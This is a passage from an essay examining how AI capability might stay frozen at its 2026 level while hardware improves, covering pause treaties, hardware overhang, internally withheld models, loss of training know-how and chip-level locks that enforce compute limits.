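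That might be just enough for Plan A, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which the United States and China pause in 2035 and start again in 2040. It is far short of the 70 years that a trillionfold gain would take at 49% a year. For rivals to keep to the agreement that long, monitoring would have to keep getting cheaper, or their rivalry would have to end.

### Would a pause store up a jump?

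Critics of a pause often object that it creates a hardware overhang. Chips would keep getting better and more numerous while training stronger models was banned, so AI would improve in one large jump when the pause ended. Shulman and Sandberg also warn of late, sudden AI, but in their scenario the delay comes from a shortage of ideas rather than a law.

The size of the jump after a pause depends on how much available compute grows during it. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. If available compute kept growing at that rate through a five-year pause, the first run afterwards could be about a thousand times as large as the last one before it.

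One reply is that chip investment would probably fall if nobody could use the chips to build better AI. If developers' budgets stayed the same and only performance per dollar improved, by 49% a year, the first run after a five-year pause would be about seven times as large. Nearly all of the thousandfold jump therefore depends on growth in spending, which the pause would discourage.

Another reply is that governments can limit chips as well. Scher and colleagues consider shutting down the existing AI chips and the industry that makes them. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, giving other countries plenty of time to intervene. They rejected this because people would lose the use of existing AI, and they rely on inspections instead. Governments could also end a pause gradually by raising the limit on training a little each year, though developers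 would have to keep obeying it as it rose.

These replies strengthen the case for a pause but not for the scenario. A pause that cuts chip investment or closes chip factories avoids the overhang by preventing far-future hardware. A pause that lets hardware keep improving could produce weak AI on very powerful computers, which is what the critics worry about, but that combination would last only until somebody broke or repealed the rule.

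### Strong models that stay inside companies

Most people might go on using today's AI even if much better AI existed. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these models are safe to release. Some want the companies to keep future models for internal use, while others want them to stop training new ones.

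If the companies and everyone else stopped training models, the best AI in existence would stay as it was. If the companies kept training models but stopped releasing them, the best AI would keep improving while the public saw no change.

A story told from ordinary people's point of view could therefore have them talking to a 2026 model on a far-future computer. This arrangement would not hold back the hardware, because the companies would still want better chips for their private models, and those models might help design them.

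But the strong AI would be hard to hide. Mills describes an option where companies keep their models private and sell the models' output in areas such as science and business. People would then see new medicines, materials and proofs arriving much faster than would be possible with the AI available to them. An Anthropic spokesperson also told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Unreleased models were behind the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

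The companies would also have to stop anyone from stealing the models or training equivalents. At the rate in the example above, an outsider could match a billion-dollar model for $100 million eight years later, and a private individual could do it after 40 years. Withholding models could plausibly keep the public several years behind, but to do so for centuries, the companies would need the same control over everyone else's computers as a treaty would require.

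Governments can restrict access too. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable for several weeks because of export controls, and that OpenAI had to release GPT-5.6 in restricted tiers. Both Anthropic models became available again, so this is evidence that governments can delay access, but not that they can prevent it for long.

### Forgetting how to train models

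AI could also stay at its current level because people lose the ability to improve it. A war or an economic collapse might destroy the companies that train large models and scatter their staff. If only tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, as Scher and colleagues suggest, those skills could easily be lost.

Chip-making is at least as fragile as AI research, because a single company in Taiwan makes almost all leading AI chips. A disaster large enough to end AI research everywhere would very probably also stop hardware progress. To produce the scenario, the disaster would have to spare the chip factories and their engineers for most of a century while preventing anyone from relearning how to train models. An ordinary bankruptcy would do much less damage, because other companies could buy the computers and hire the researchers.

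The surviving AI would make the knowledge even harder to lose. Models from 2026 can explain how training works, write much of the code and run experiments, so a society that still had them could use them to relearn what it had forgotten. Forgetting would be more plausible if the surviving AI dated from 2010, because nobody can learn how to build a language model from a chess engine or a spam filter.

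A writer could instead have people inherit far-future computers that they no longer know how to make. This avoids the problem of who keeps improving the chips. But the people who built the computers presumably had better AI too, so the writer has to explain why the computers survived and the AI on them did not.

### A lock in every chip

An agreement that left hardware free to improve would last longest if the chips themselves enforced it. Scher and colleagues want engineers to develop tamper-resistant parts that detect whether a chip is training a new model or running an old one. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* discusses proposals that go further and would give each country a key to the others' AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt development by withholding its key.

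This could solve the problem of numbers, because the check would be built into every new chip. The price of a banned run would no longer matter much if no chip on sale would carry it out. Somebody would still have to control every factory able to make chips without the lock, which is easier while there are only a few such factories.

However, Scher and colleagues note that the technology for remote checks is at an early stage, and that owners could probably get around the checks if inspectors didn't know where the chips were. At first, inspectors would need to visit the chips in person.

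Training would also be harder to lock out on future chips than on present ones. A chip a trillion times faster than an H100 could do the 10²⁴ FLOP that the treaty forbids in a thousandth of a second, so a cheat could hide a training run inside almost any other calculation. The lock would have to detect training however it was disguised, and also prevent an old model from doing AI research, while still allowing weather forecasts and games.

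If engineers could build such a lock and governments kept control of the factories, AI could stay at its 2026 level on far-future hardware for a very long time. The society would probably be different in other ways, though. Nobody could run a new program until the chip had checked that it was allowed.
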